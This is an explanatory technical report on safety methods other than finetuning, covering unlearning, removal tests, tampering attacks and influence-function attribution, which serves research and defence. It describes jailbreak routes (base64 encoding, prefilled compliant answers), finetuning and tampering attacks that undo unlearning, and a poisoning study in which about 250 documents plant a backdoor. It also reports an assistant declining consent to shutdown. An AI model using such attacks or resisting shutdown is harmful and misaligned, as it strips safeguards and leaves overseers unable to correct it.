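# Making language models safer without finetuning: data curation, compression, model editing and ablation

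## What these methods change and why they are used

A language model is a computer program that, given the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Chatbots run on large language models, and their developers want them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a pathogen more contagious. Developers usually get a model to refuse by finetuning it, which means training it further after it has learned most of what it knows. They can also make a model safer by changing the text it learns from, compressing the finished model, editing its internal numbers directly or switching off parts of it. The main question about these other methods is whether they remove a dangerous ability from the model or only hide it, as finetuning often does.

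### How developers make a language model

A language model is trained on a corpus, a very large body of text, most of it crawled from the web. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model works through this text and predicts each next token. Nobody selects which facts it learns. It picks up grammar, chemistry and insults because they all help with prediction.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and passes a new list to the layer above. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They exist only while the model is processing a particular piece of text, whereas the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next until someone changes them.

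To adjust a weight *w*, the training program computes its gradient, ∂L/∂w: how fast the prediction error L (the "loss") would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Finetuning repeats this procedure on a smaller dataset chosen to change how the model behaves, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. It also uses a smaller learning rate, typically one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average, according to *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023).

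### Capability and behaviour

A model's behaviour is what it does in ordinary use, while its capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to elicit it. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents behaves safely, but its refusals are not evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

Jain and colleagues needed a stricter definition for their experiments. They define a model as having a capability over some range of inputs if a simple linear readout of its activations at some layer gives the right answer, regardless of what the model outputs. The range matters because a capability can be limited to certain inputs. For example, an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

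The same distinction applies to safety methods. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper which argues that controlling capabilities should be a goal separate from alignment, distinguish suppression from removal. A suppressed capability comes back with little effort, whereas a model must learn a removed one almost afresh. (The usual check is to train the treated model on the dangerous material again and time the recovery.)

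### The wrapper finding

Jain and colleagues built models small enough to test which of these two things finetuning does. In their main experiment, they pretrained a small network to count letters in strings, with far more training on *a* than on *b*, and then finetuned it to count *b*. In some runs, every string in the finetuning data had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one.

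Finetuning left the network's old ability to count *a*s in place and added a thin transformation on top of it, which the researchers call a "wrapper". When they deleted only 5 to 15 neurons from a network finetuned at a low learning rate, it went back to counting *a*s and got worse at the new task. A linear readout could also still recover the number of *a*s from the activations.

They also retrained such networks on the old task. When pretraining had included plenty of practice on *b*, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. When pretraining had deliberately included little practice, it took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 steps at a higher learning rate for a control network that had started from the other letter. This is a real speedup, though less dramatic than the paper's term "revival" might suggest.

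A second experiment used models that write simple children's stories. The researchers pretrained them on stories that included plot twists, finetuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The fairest comparison is between one finetuned model and a control pretrained without twists, since both began this last stage with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the finetuned model had reached 56% and the control 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 the control had caught up. The finetuned model's early lead indicates that some of its ability to write twists had survived the finetuning. The percentages fluctuate (another variant went from 88% to 50% and back up to 75%), which suggests small samples. The models are also tiny by current standards, and in the counting task higher learning rates sometimes disturbed the old capability.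 The mechanism is well documented, but it may or may not dominate in large models.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in larger models, which keep undesirable knowledge after safety finetuning and can lose their safeguards after a little further finetuning on harmful examples. As few as ten such examples have been enough, according to the literature summary in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). Anwar and colleagues identified two gaps: researchers had no reliable methods for cleanly removing specific information from a model, and finetuning can only counter capabilities that the developer knows about. GPT-4, for example, could read base64, a scheme that encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and attackers used this to get requests past its refusal training. Anwar and colleagues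 ask whether compressing a model might remove such unknown capabilities. They also report that finetuning sometimes adds new capabilities, which fits badly with the wrapper picture.

### Is refusal training shallow?

Much of the later debate is about whether refusal training is "shallow". The word is used for two claims that are easily confused, one about where in an answer the training has its effect and the other about what remains in the weights after training.

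The claim that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). If this is right, an attacker who can supply a compliant opening gets the rest of the answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the refusal-trained model Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when they were made plainly and 84.9% when the attacker wrote the start of the answer.

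This kind of shallowness looks fixable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training on preference data raised the average suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens to 9.0 on the paper's measure, from 3.3 with the standard recipe. A model's recognition of harm also persists after the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart from these activations as the answer got longer.

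A model that keeps refusing for a hundred tokens may still have the harmful knowledge, and further training may undo the refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals survive further training. It found that a model learns a stock refusal in much the same way as an arbitrary fixed sentence, reproducing either almost perfectly within about 100 steps. Varied refusals that engage with each request lasted longer, but the results for Mistral-7B suggest that they are not nearly enough. With this method, the model's share of harmful answers rose from 10.5% after safety training to 70.1% after further finetuning on harmless data. Every other variant tested on that model ended between 73.2% and 86.5%.

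Evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. The experiments in *SafeEvo* (2026) found working refusal circuits (sets of connected components that together produce a refusal) in base models before any safety training, and these circuits drifted gradually as the training went on. This fits the idea that finetuning reworks what pretraining has already built, but it does not show that finetuning does nothing else. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, rightly notes that the evidence is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models but does not establish that post-training changes only style.

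### What finetuning does well

Finetuning can still work well. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, finetuned three base models in three different ways and attacked them with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in plain and disguised forms. Training on pairs of better and worse answers cut the attack success rate from 65.5% to 1.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.1% to zero on Gemma-2-9B. But it also made the Llama model refuse 34.4% of harmless questions that merely look suspicious, up from 6.0%. This over-refusal varies with the method. When the researchers trained Gemma on written-out reasoning about each request instead, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time and over-refusal was only 0.8%. No method they tried met all their goals, and a second set of jailbreak prompts got through the best Llama model 21.8% of the time.

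Finetuning also takes little compute. The safety training that Zou and colleagues describe took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor. If it goes wrong, a developer can change the examples and rerun it the same day, whereas fixing a mistake in the pretraining data requires an expensive new pretraining run.

Many users are not determined attackers. Someone using a hosted chatbot cannot change its weights, so a capability may be quite well hidden from them even if a few hours of retraining would bring it back. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that control methods in general can be useful even when they remove a capability imperfectly, because most adversaries have limited resources and the methods make the capability harder to reach. This argument is much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and finetune, so alternatives to finetuning have the most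 to offer there.

### Where the border runs

Unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose specific knowledge. Most current unlearning methods take gradient steps on a finished model, so they are forms of finetuning, even though they sound like alternatives to it. Two of them serve here as comparisons.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) takes a forget set, text that stands for what the model should lose, and finetunes the model until that text produces meaningless activations at a chosen layer. The target is *c·u*, where *u* is a random direction and *c* a constant, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines it. A further term, which *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also describes, holds the activations on a retain set of harmless text close to those of a frozen copy of the original:

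L = ‖M(x_forget) − c·u‖² + β · ‖M(x_retain) − M_frozen(x_retain)‖²

Here M stands for the activations at the chosen layer and β for the weight on the retain term.

Results from CUT, a closely related method that steers activations towards those of a "novice", show why such methods attracted attention. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used CUT to lower a 7-billion-parameter model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, Siddiqui and colleagues cite later work in which supposedly unlearned knowledge re-emerged.

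Circuit breaking (Zou et al.) uses examples of harmful answers to train a small set of add-on weights until the model's activations on that text are at right angles to the original model's. A retain term again keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original. When the model starts a harmful answer, its activations no longer support continuing it, and the output tends to become incoherent.

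Methods that leave the weights unchanged are at the other edge of the subject. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), redirecting a model's activations as it runs reduced its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and lowered its general knowledge score by less than one point. Because the weights are unchanged, anyone who has them can run the model without the redirection. This report includes such methods because they share tools with ablation, which switches off part of a network. It excludes filters and monitors that surround a model without changing anything inside it.

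This report includes two borderline cases that involve training. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate an existing one. It uses gradients throughout, but the new model starts from its own weights and may never learn what is missing from the imitation data. Training with masked gradients lets dangerous text update only a reserved set of weights, which the developer later deletes. This training typically happens during pretraining, and the deletion requires no further training.

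The table lists the methods roughly in the order a developer could apply them, with the finetuning methods last for comparison.

| Method | When it applies | Access it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training text | Before pretraining | The corpus and the budget for a pretraining run | What the model ever learns |
| Adding, rewriting or labelling training text | Before or during pretraining | The same | What the model learns and in what context |
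| Training with masked gradients | Usually during pretraining | The training run, plus labels on dangerous text | Where in the weights a capability forms; deletion follows |
| Training data attribution | After training, as a diagnosis | The training data and usually the weights | Nothing directly; it guides changes to the data |
| Pruning, quantisation and low-rank approximation | After training | The weights, often with a small sample of text | The number or precision of the weights |
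| Distillation | After training a first model | The first model's outputs and the budget to train a second | Everything: the result is a new model |
| Model editing | After training | The weights and examples of the target fact or behaviour | A small, computed part of the weights |
| Ablation | After training, permanently or at each run | The weights and activations | Chosen neurons, connections, directions or modules |
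| Activation redirection | At each run | Control over the running model | Activations only |
| *Comparison:* refusal finetuning | After pretraining | The weights and example answers or preferences | Many weights, each by a little |
| *Comparison:* RMU and circuit breaking | After pretraining | The weights, a forget set and a retain set | Weights in chosen layers, or small add-on weights |

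## Choosing what to remove and testing whether it is gone

Before picking a method, a developer has to decide what to remove from the model and how to test whether it is gone. Most disagreements about whether a capability has been removed come from using different tests.

### Naming the target

The target may be a single fact (the year the World Health Organization was founded), a field of knowledge (virology), a skill (writing code that exploits a security flaw) or a tendency (insulting the user). Facts are the easiest to test, because each has a right answer and a tester can pick facts that can't be inferred from one another. Skills are harder to test because, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, an ability like coding is hard to divide into parts that can be learned independently. For a tendency, the tester has to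 measure how often the model does something as well as whether it can.

Most of the evidence is about excluding fields of knowledge, often harmless ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of their models because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Both subjects are reasonable substitutes for dangerous knowledge, but neither experiment shows directly what would happen if developers tried to remove a weapons-related skill from a frontier model.

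Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of removal for facts that nobody could guess. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training and *U* the removal method. The information is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948, the treated weights would look no different. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so researchers have to approximate it with tests.

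### Three sets of text and a reference model

A developer needs a forget set and a retain set, like those that RMU uses, and a third set of harmless material closely related to the target. Without the third set, a method that removes all of biology looks as good as one that removes only the work on dangerous pathogens. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology, they measured the damage separately on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and on distant subjects such as history. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) targeted knowledge related to biological threats and used school and college biology questions as the related set, leaving out virology questions because they overlap too much with the target. Developers have to judge which material belongs to the target and which is only related to it, and the measured side effects depend on that choice.

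The developer then needs to know how a model without the knowledge would behave. The ideal reference is a model with the same design and amount of training that never saw the forget data. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without the threat-related text, which allows this comparison, but few others can afford to do the same.

Teaching a model invented facts by finetuning and then making it forget some of them takes less compute, because a reference model that never learned those facts needs only another short finetuning run. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used TOFU, a popular benchmark that works this way. When the researchers trained the models again on the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, the new method resisted relearning better than three older ones but not as well as a model retrained without those facts.

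However, tests on invented facts may overstate how well a method works. Deeb and Roger found that two of the three unlearning methods they tested did much better on made-up birthdays learned in finetuning than on facts learned in pretraining. They suspect that Jain and colleagues' wrapper finding explains the difference.

### Asking questions

The least demanding test is to ask the model directly about the target. A model that fails to answer probably won't volunteer the knowledge in ordinary use, but the test shows little more than that. According to *K-Bench* (2026), evaluations of unlearning methods that change the weights generally rest on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is a sufficient check for leftover knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), however, classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, which holds up only against people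 who send ordinary prompts.

A tester can then rephrase the questions, translate them, or put several solved examples in front of each one (a few-shot prompt). Deeb and Roger cite an earlier study in which a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books revealed information once researchers changed the format of the questions. Automated searches for prompts go further. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), preference training reduced a model's overlap with the expected answers from 0.062 to zero on one test concept, yet a prompt search still succeeded in 40% of cases. (The search scored zero on the untreated model, so this figure is hard to read as a share of knowledge recovered.)

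Passing these tests shows only that the prompts the testers tried did not work. A search can find weaknesses but cannot establish that there are none, because there are too many possible prompts to try. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the universe.

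### Looking at activations

Someone who has the weights can train a linear probe, a simple readout like the one Jain and colleagues used, to recover the right answer from the model's activations. They can also adjust the activations while the model runs and check whether its answers improve.

If a probe can recover the answers from a model, that is good evidence that the knowledge is still there, but a failed probe is only weak evidence that it has gone. Deeb and Roger report that probes do badly on models treated with RMU, although jailbreak prompts can still get the knowledge out of those models. A probe that detects only the subject is also weaker evidence than one that recovers answers, because a model can recognise a subject without knowing much about it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as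 an ordinary model could.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses internal measurements to predict what later training will bring back. Across 11 treated models, those with larger internal changes on the target material tended to recover more of it under relearning (a rank correlation of 0.65). Eleven models are too few to draw firm conclusions from, and the paper warns against treating a large internal change as proof of removal.

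### Finetuning on unrelated text

The next test trains the treated model on ordinary text unrelated to the target, such as Wikipedia articles. If knowledge of pathogens comes back, it must have been in the weights all along, because the training text didn't contain it. The main alternative explanation is that the removal method damaged the model's general ability to answer questions and the extra training repaired it. A tester can check this with scores on the retain set.

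This test is also realistic, since companies routinely finetune open-weight models on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, one of the two finetuning methods described earlier, quickly stopped working under such training. Even storing the weights at lower precision can undo some unlearning. If a model passes, the removal can survive normal adaptation by people who mean no harm, but someone with the right training material may still be able to undo it.

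### Relearning the forget data

The most severe test is to finetune the model on the forget data itself. Take an invented model that gets 50% of four-choice questions right before removal, 30% after removal and 45% after relearning. Guessing gives 25%, so only the part of each score above 25% counts as knowledge:

share that survives removal = (30 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 20%

share of the loss that relearning restores = (45 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 75%

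The drop from 50% to 30% removes four fifths of the above-chance score, though only two fifths of the raw score. Relearning then recovers three quarters of the loss.

Che and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, aiming to remove the hazardous biology knowledge covered by WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues built. They then tested the resulting models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to the activations or weights. The table shows five of the methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set, ELM is another method for erasing concepts, and TAR is meant to make a model resistant to tampering. The restored share is calculated from the rounded accuracies.

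| Method | WMDP biology after removal | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Share of the loss restored by tampering | Quality of long answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | about 100% | 0.76 |
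| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking looks excellent until someone touches the weights. Che and colleagues also gave each model an unlearning score, which subtracts the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge and divides the result by the most knowledge the model could have lost:

score = [(WMDP before − WMDP after) − (utility before − utility after)] / (WMDP before − chance)

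A score of 1 means that the model guesses at random on the target and is otherwise unharmed. Circuit breaking scored 0.96, the best of the eight methods, but tampering reversed nine tenths of its effect. A developer who ranked methods by this score alone would choose circuit breaking and trust it too much. TAR resisted tampering but scored 0.09 because its models struggled to write fluently, which makes its resistance much less useful.

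The finetuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

These finetuning tests are also informative for hosted models. The better of two finetuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 treated models. When the UK AI Security Institute contributed its own prompt attacks, this held for 60. Finetuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract. All 65 models were made from the same original model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

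### Uncovering or teaching?

Training on the forget data is a flawed test because a rise in the score may mean that the training uncovered hidden knowledge or that it taught the knowledge again. Sixteen steps leave little room for teaching, but nobody can say exactly how many steps relearning from scratch would take without a reference model.

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them (628), and tested it on the remaining 157. Knowing when one event happened does not help to date another, so a correct answer on the held-back facts has to come from information still in the weights. In a check on the invented birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them reached only 31.2% after the same retraining, not far above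 chance.

With Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, retraining brought accuracy on facts from pretraining most of the way back. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate of at least 88%, which they define as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

The 88% recovery rate is a ratio of two accuracies, both of which include points from guessing, so it does not mean that 88% of the lost score came back. In the invented example, if retraining left the original model at 50%, the recovery rate would be 45/50, or 90%, although relearning restored only 75% of the loss. A model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 50% from guessing, so I(U(θ); Y) = 0 does not imply a recovery rate of zero. The finding is still solid, because the accuracies after retraining were close to their original levels.

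More aggressive unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts. They also built a model that hid some people's birthdays but still gave other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

Failing this test is strong evidence that a model still contains the facts, but passing is only moderately strong evidence that they are gone. A model could pass and still contain them if the method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering some would not necessarily uncover the rest. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't be used for most skills.

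### Newer results

Unlearning methods from 2026 have not clearly avoided this problem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* tested models that had supposedly lost hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, and found that a modest amount of relearning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, but its results deteriorated after a single pass through the forget set.

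*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that relearning easily reverses existing methods because they mostly change the directions along which activations vary most. The researchers instead targeted directions along which activations vary much less, and they report much less recovery on WMDP and on Deeb and Roger's set of historical dates. These results come from the method's own developers, and earlier claims of resistance have not held up. For example, Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to withstand finetuning, and recovered the knowledge after trying a wider range of training settings.

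A claim that a model resists relearning therefore means little unless it states how much training the attack used. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on threat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, a far harder test than 16 steps. Their filtered models withstood it much better than their circuit-broken ones. Any capable model can presumably learn the material eventually, so passing such a test shows that relearning takes more training than the tester used. If the model relearns no faster than a reference model that never saw the data, that is about as close as anyone can come to demonstrating removal.

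### When a test score misleads

All of these tests depend on the score, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the public test, just four points above this rule, which requires no knowledge of biology.

They therefore made two stricter versions. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and uses the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusted for length, so the model cannot compare the options. This version leaves out questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

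Because of this flaw, the invented example's rise from 30% to 45% on the original WMDP questions could mean that the model had relearned how to spot long answers. Most of the scores after tampering in Che and colleagues' study are well above 46%, so this shortcut cannot fully explain them. The scores near 25% before tampering are also suspicious, because someone who knew no biology but was good at exams would do better. The low scores suggest that the methods disrupted the model's handling of the questions as well as its access to the answers.

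The improved versions still test factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not measure the ability to carry out a biological attack, which may also require using tools and interpreting images.

Small models often cannot answer such questions, so researchers measure their loss on forget-set text instead. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A high loss may indicate ignorance, but it may also indicate miscalibration, meaning badly scaled probabilities. A model that knew nothing and gave all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A higher loss means that something is pushing the probability of the right words below what uniform guessing would give.

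Shilov and colleagues correct for miscalibration after deleting part of a network. They train one number per vocabulary token, which raises or lowers that token's probability everywhere, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. These numbers are too few to hold much biology, so if training them sharply lowers the loss, much of the loss was due to miscalibration. They also check the loss token by token, because a few extreme values could make the average high even if the model still predicts most of the text well.

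### Converting a loss into training compute

Even a well-calibrated loss is hard to interpret. Going from 10 to 9 takes far less training than going from 3 to 2. Shilov and colleagues therefore express a loss as the amount of training compute (the total number of calculations) that would have produced it in an ordinary model. They train ordinary models of several sizes on unfiltered text and fit a curve relating the loss ℓ to the compute *C*:

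ℓ = α · C^(−β)

Here α and β are constants that the fit determines. Solving for *C* gives the compute-equivalent of any loss:

C_equivalent = (α / ℓ)^(1/β)

If a treated model was trained with 100 units of compute but predicts biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 5, it has lost 95% of its effective compute on biology, a 20-fold slowdown. Repeating the calculation on the related set measures the side effects in the same units.

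Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text for their largest filtered model, but their largest models used only about 100 times as much compute as their smallest. An unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any they trained, so the figure appears to depend on extending the fitted line well past the data. A very large slowdown is credible, but the exact factor is less so.

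The conversion also works badly for methods that scramble a model's activations. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a model treated with RMU began with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models. That loss would convert to an enormous slowdown, but it fell almost at once when they finetuned the model on medical papers.

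## Tracing a behaviour to the training examples behind it

A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour in a model will want to know which training examples produced it, because those are the ones to remove or change. Training data attribution means estimating how much each example contributed. The exact method is to retrain the model without the example and compare the results. This takes a full training run for every example tested, and a single pretraining run can cost millions of dollars, so nobody does it for large models. Researchers instead try to use one finished model to estimate what retraining would do.

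### The influence function

The usual estimate is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive it by changing the weight of an example slightly instead of deleting it. Let θ stand for all the model's weights, N for the number of training examples and L for the loss on one example. Giving the example *z* an extra weight ε changes the training problem to

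θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

With ε = 0 this is the original training set. Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of *z*, and setting it to −1/N removes *z*.

At the best weights, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Raising ε disturbs that balance by adding a little of ∇L(z, θ), the gradient of the example's loss, and the weights have to move until the balance returns. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that records how the gradient for each weight changes when any other weight changes. The two effects cancel when H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, which gives

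dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

The developer cares about some behaviour f(θ), such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule,

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, together with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian shrinks this push in directions where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the whole training set, and enlarges it in directions that the data hardly constrain. The first factor measures how much the behaviour changes when the weights move that way. A positive score means that another copy of the example should make the behaviour stronger.

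A model with only one weight is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that θ is a single number trained to be as close as possible to 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(z − θ)² on each. The best θ is the mean, 3. To estimate what θ would be without the 6:

- the gradient of the loss on the 6 is θ − 6 = −3
- the Hessian of the average loss is 1
- the behaviour is θ itself, so its gradient is 1
- the influence is −(1 × 1 × −3) = 3
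- removal means ε = −1/3, so the predicted change is 3 × (−1/3) = −1

The formula predicts that the estimate will fall from 3 to 2, but the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The prediction is wrong because the formula keeps the Hessian at 1, whereas removing one of the three examples lowers it to 2/3. Dividing −1 by 2/3 gives the correct change, −1.5. For one number among a million, the same error would be about one part in a million, but removing many examples at once makes it noticeable again. In this toy model, removing a fifth of the data changes the mean by 1.25 times the predicted amount.

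A more serious problem with neural networks is that the derivation assumes there is one best setting of the weights and that training has reached it. A large network has many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them, so the Hessian may not have an inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a reformulation from 2022, which estimates how the finished weights would shift if the model had to do better on *z* while being penalised for changing its other outputs and for moving its weights. In practice, this means replacing H with G + λI, where G is an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant that guarantees an inverse.

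The answer is well defined but not quite what the developer wanted to know. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss cases where training forms a complex new circuit or reorganises the model's internal representations.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Earlier methods avoided storing the matrix and approximated the answer iteratively. They often needed thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and had to start again for each new behaviour.

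EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) gets around this with two simplifications and a correction. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight on a given token is the activation coming in multiplied by an error signal coming back from the layer's output. EK-FAC treats the two as statistically independent and builds the layer's matrix from two small ones:

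G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S

A records how the incoming activations vary together, and S does the same for the error signals. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix has a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each.

The independence assumption is not really true, so the method needs a correction. EK-FAC keeps the main directions of variation (the eigenvectors) from A and S, but measures how much real gradients vary along each one. To apply the inverse, it writes a gradient in terms of these directions, divides each component by the measured variance plus λ, and converts the result back.

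Grosse and colleagues then had to compute a gradient for every training sequence they wanted to score, which for a whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. They tried a keyword search that picked 10,000 candidates for each query, but this misses influential text that shares few words with the query. As an alternative, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and reused each gradient for many queries.

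In their tests, EK-FAC matched the reformulated target about as well as the slow step-by-step method, and better than multiplying the two gradients together. The tests used models of up to 810 million parameters and did not compare the scores with actual retraining, which would have taken too much compute. They computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured the effect of this shortcut on a very small model. Leaving the attention layers out of the calculation lowered accuracy from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper does not treat this loss, about a seventh of the score, as substantial.

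### What large models draw on

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four pretrained models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant declines because it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases with this answer but were unrelated in meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and another about an Israeli coalition government. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a story in which a ship's crew prepares to leave behind a computer called Hal, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

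Other queries showed the same change with model size. When the query was a word problem about selling hair clips, an influential passage for the smallest model was from a lawsuit about elevator clips, while one for the largest was a worked problem about the average number of friends in a group. In the smallest model, English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of a query, but their influence grew steadily as models got larger.

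A developer who deleted the ten most influential sequences would probably change the model's answers very little, because the answers studied seem to come from a great many examples. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but no single sequence had much influence. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries for which Grosse and colleagues plotted the distribution.

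A training sequence had significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. Reversing the order brought the influence close to zero, even when a human reader would learn the same thing from either version. This suggests that the models learn some associations in one direction only, though the result could also be partly due to a limitation of the method.

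Grosse and colleagues also conclude that when a model plays a role, such as an AI that resists shutdown, it is imitating similar behaviour in its training text rather than planning. This is plausible, and experiments that add or remove training text about AI can test it more directly. But the influence scores were computed for pretrained models, and the shutdown answer came from a larger, finetuned assistant. The scores can identify texts that made such an answer possible, but they can't explain why the finetuned assistant gave it.

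Researchers can also divide a sequence's influence score among its tokens, and they often find that one sentence accounts for most of it. Work on attribution later inspired Rathi and Radford to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

### When a few examples have a large effect

Some behaviours can be traced to a small number of training examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) put malicious documents into the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, an unwanted response to a trigger phrase, at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A developer who checks only the percentage of malicious documents in a corpus could therefore badly underestimate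 the risk. Attribution should work best when a behaviour comes from so few documents, but it needs an observed behaviour to start from, so it cannot trace a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

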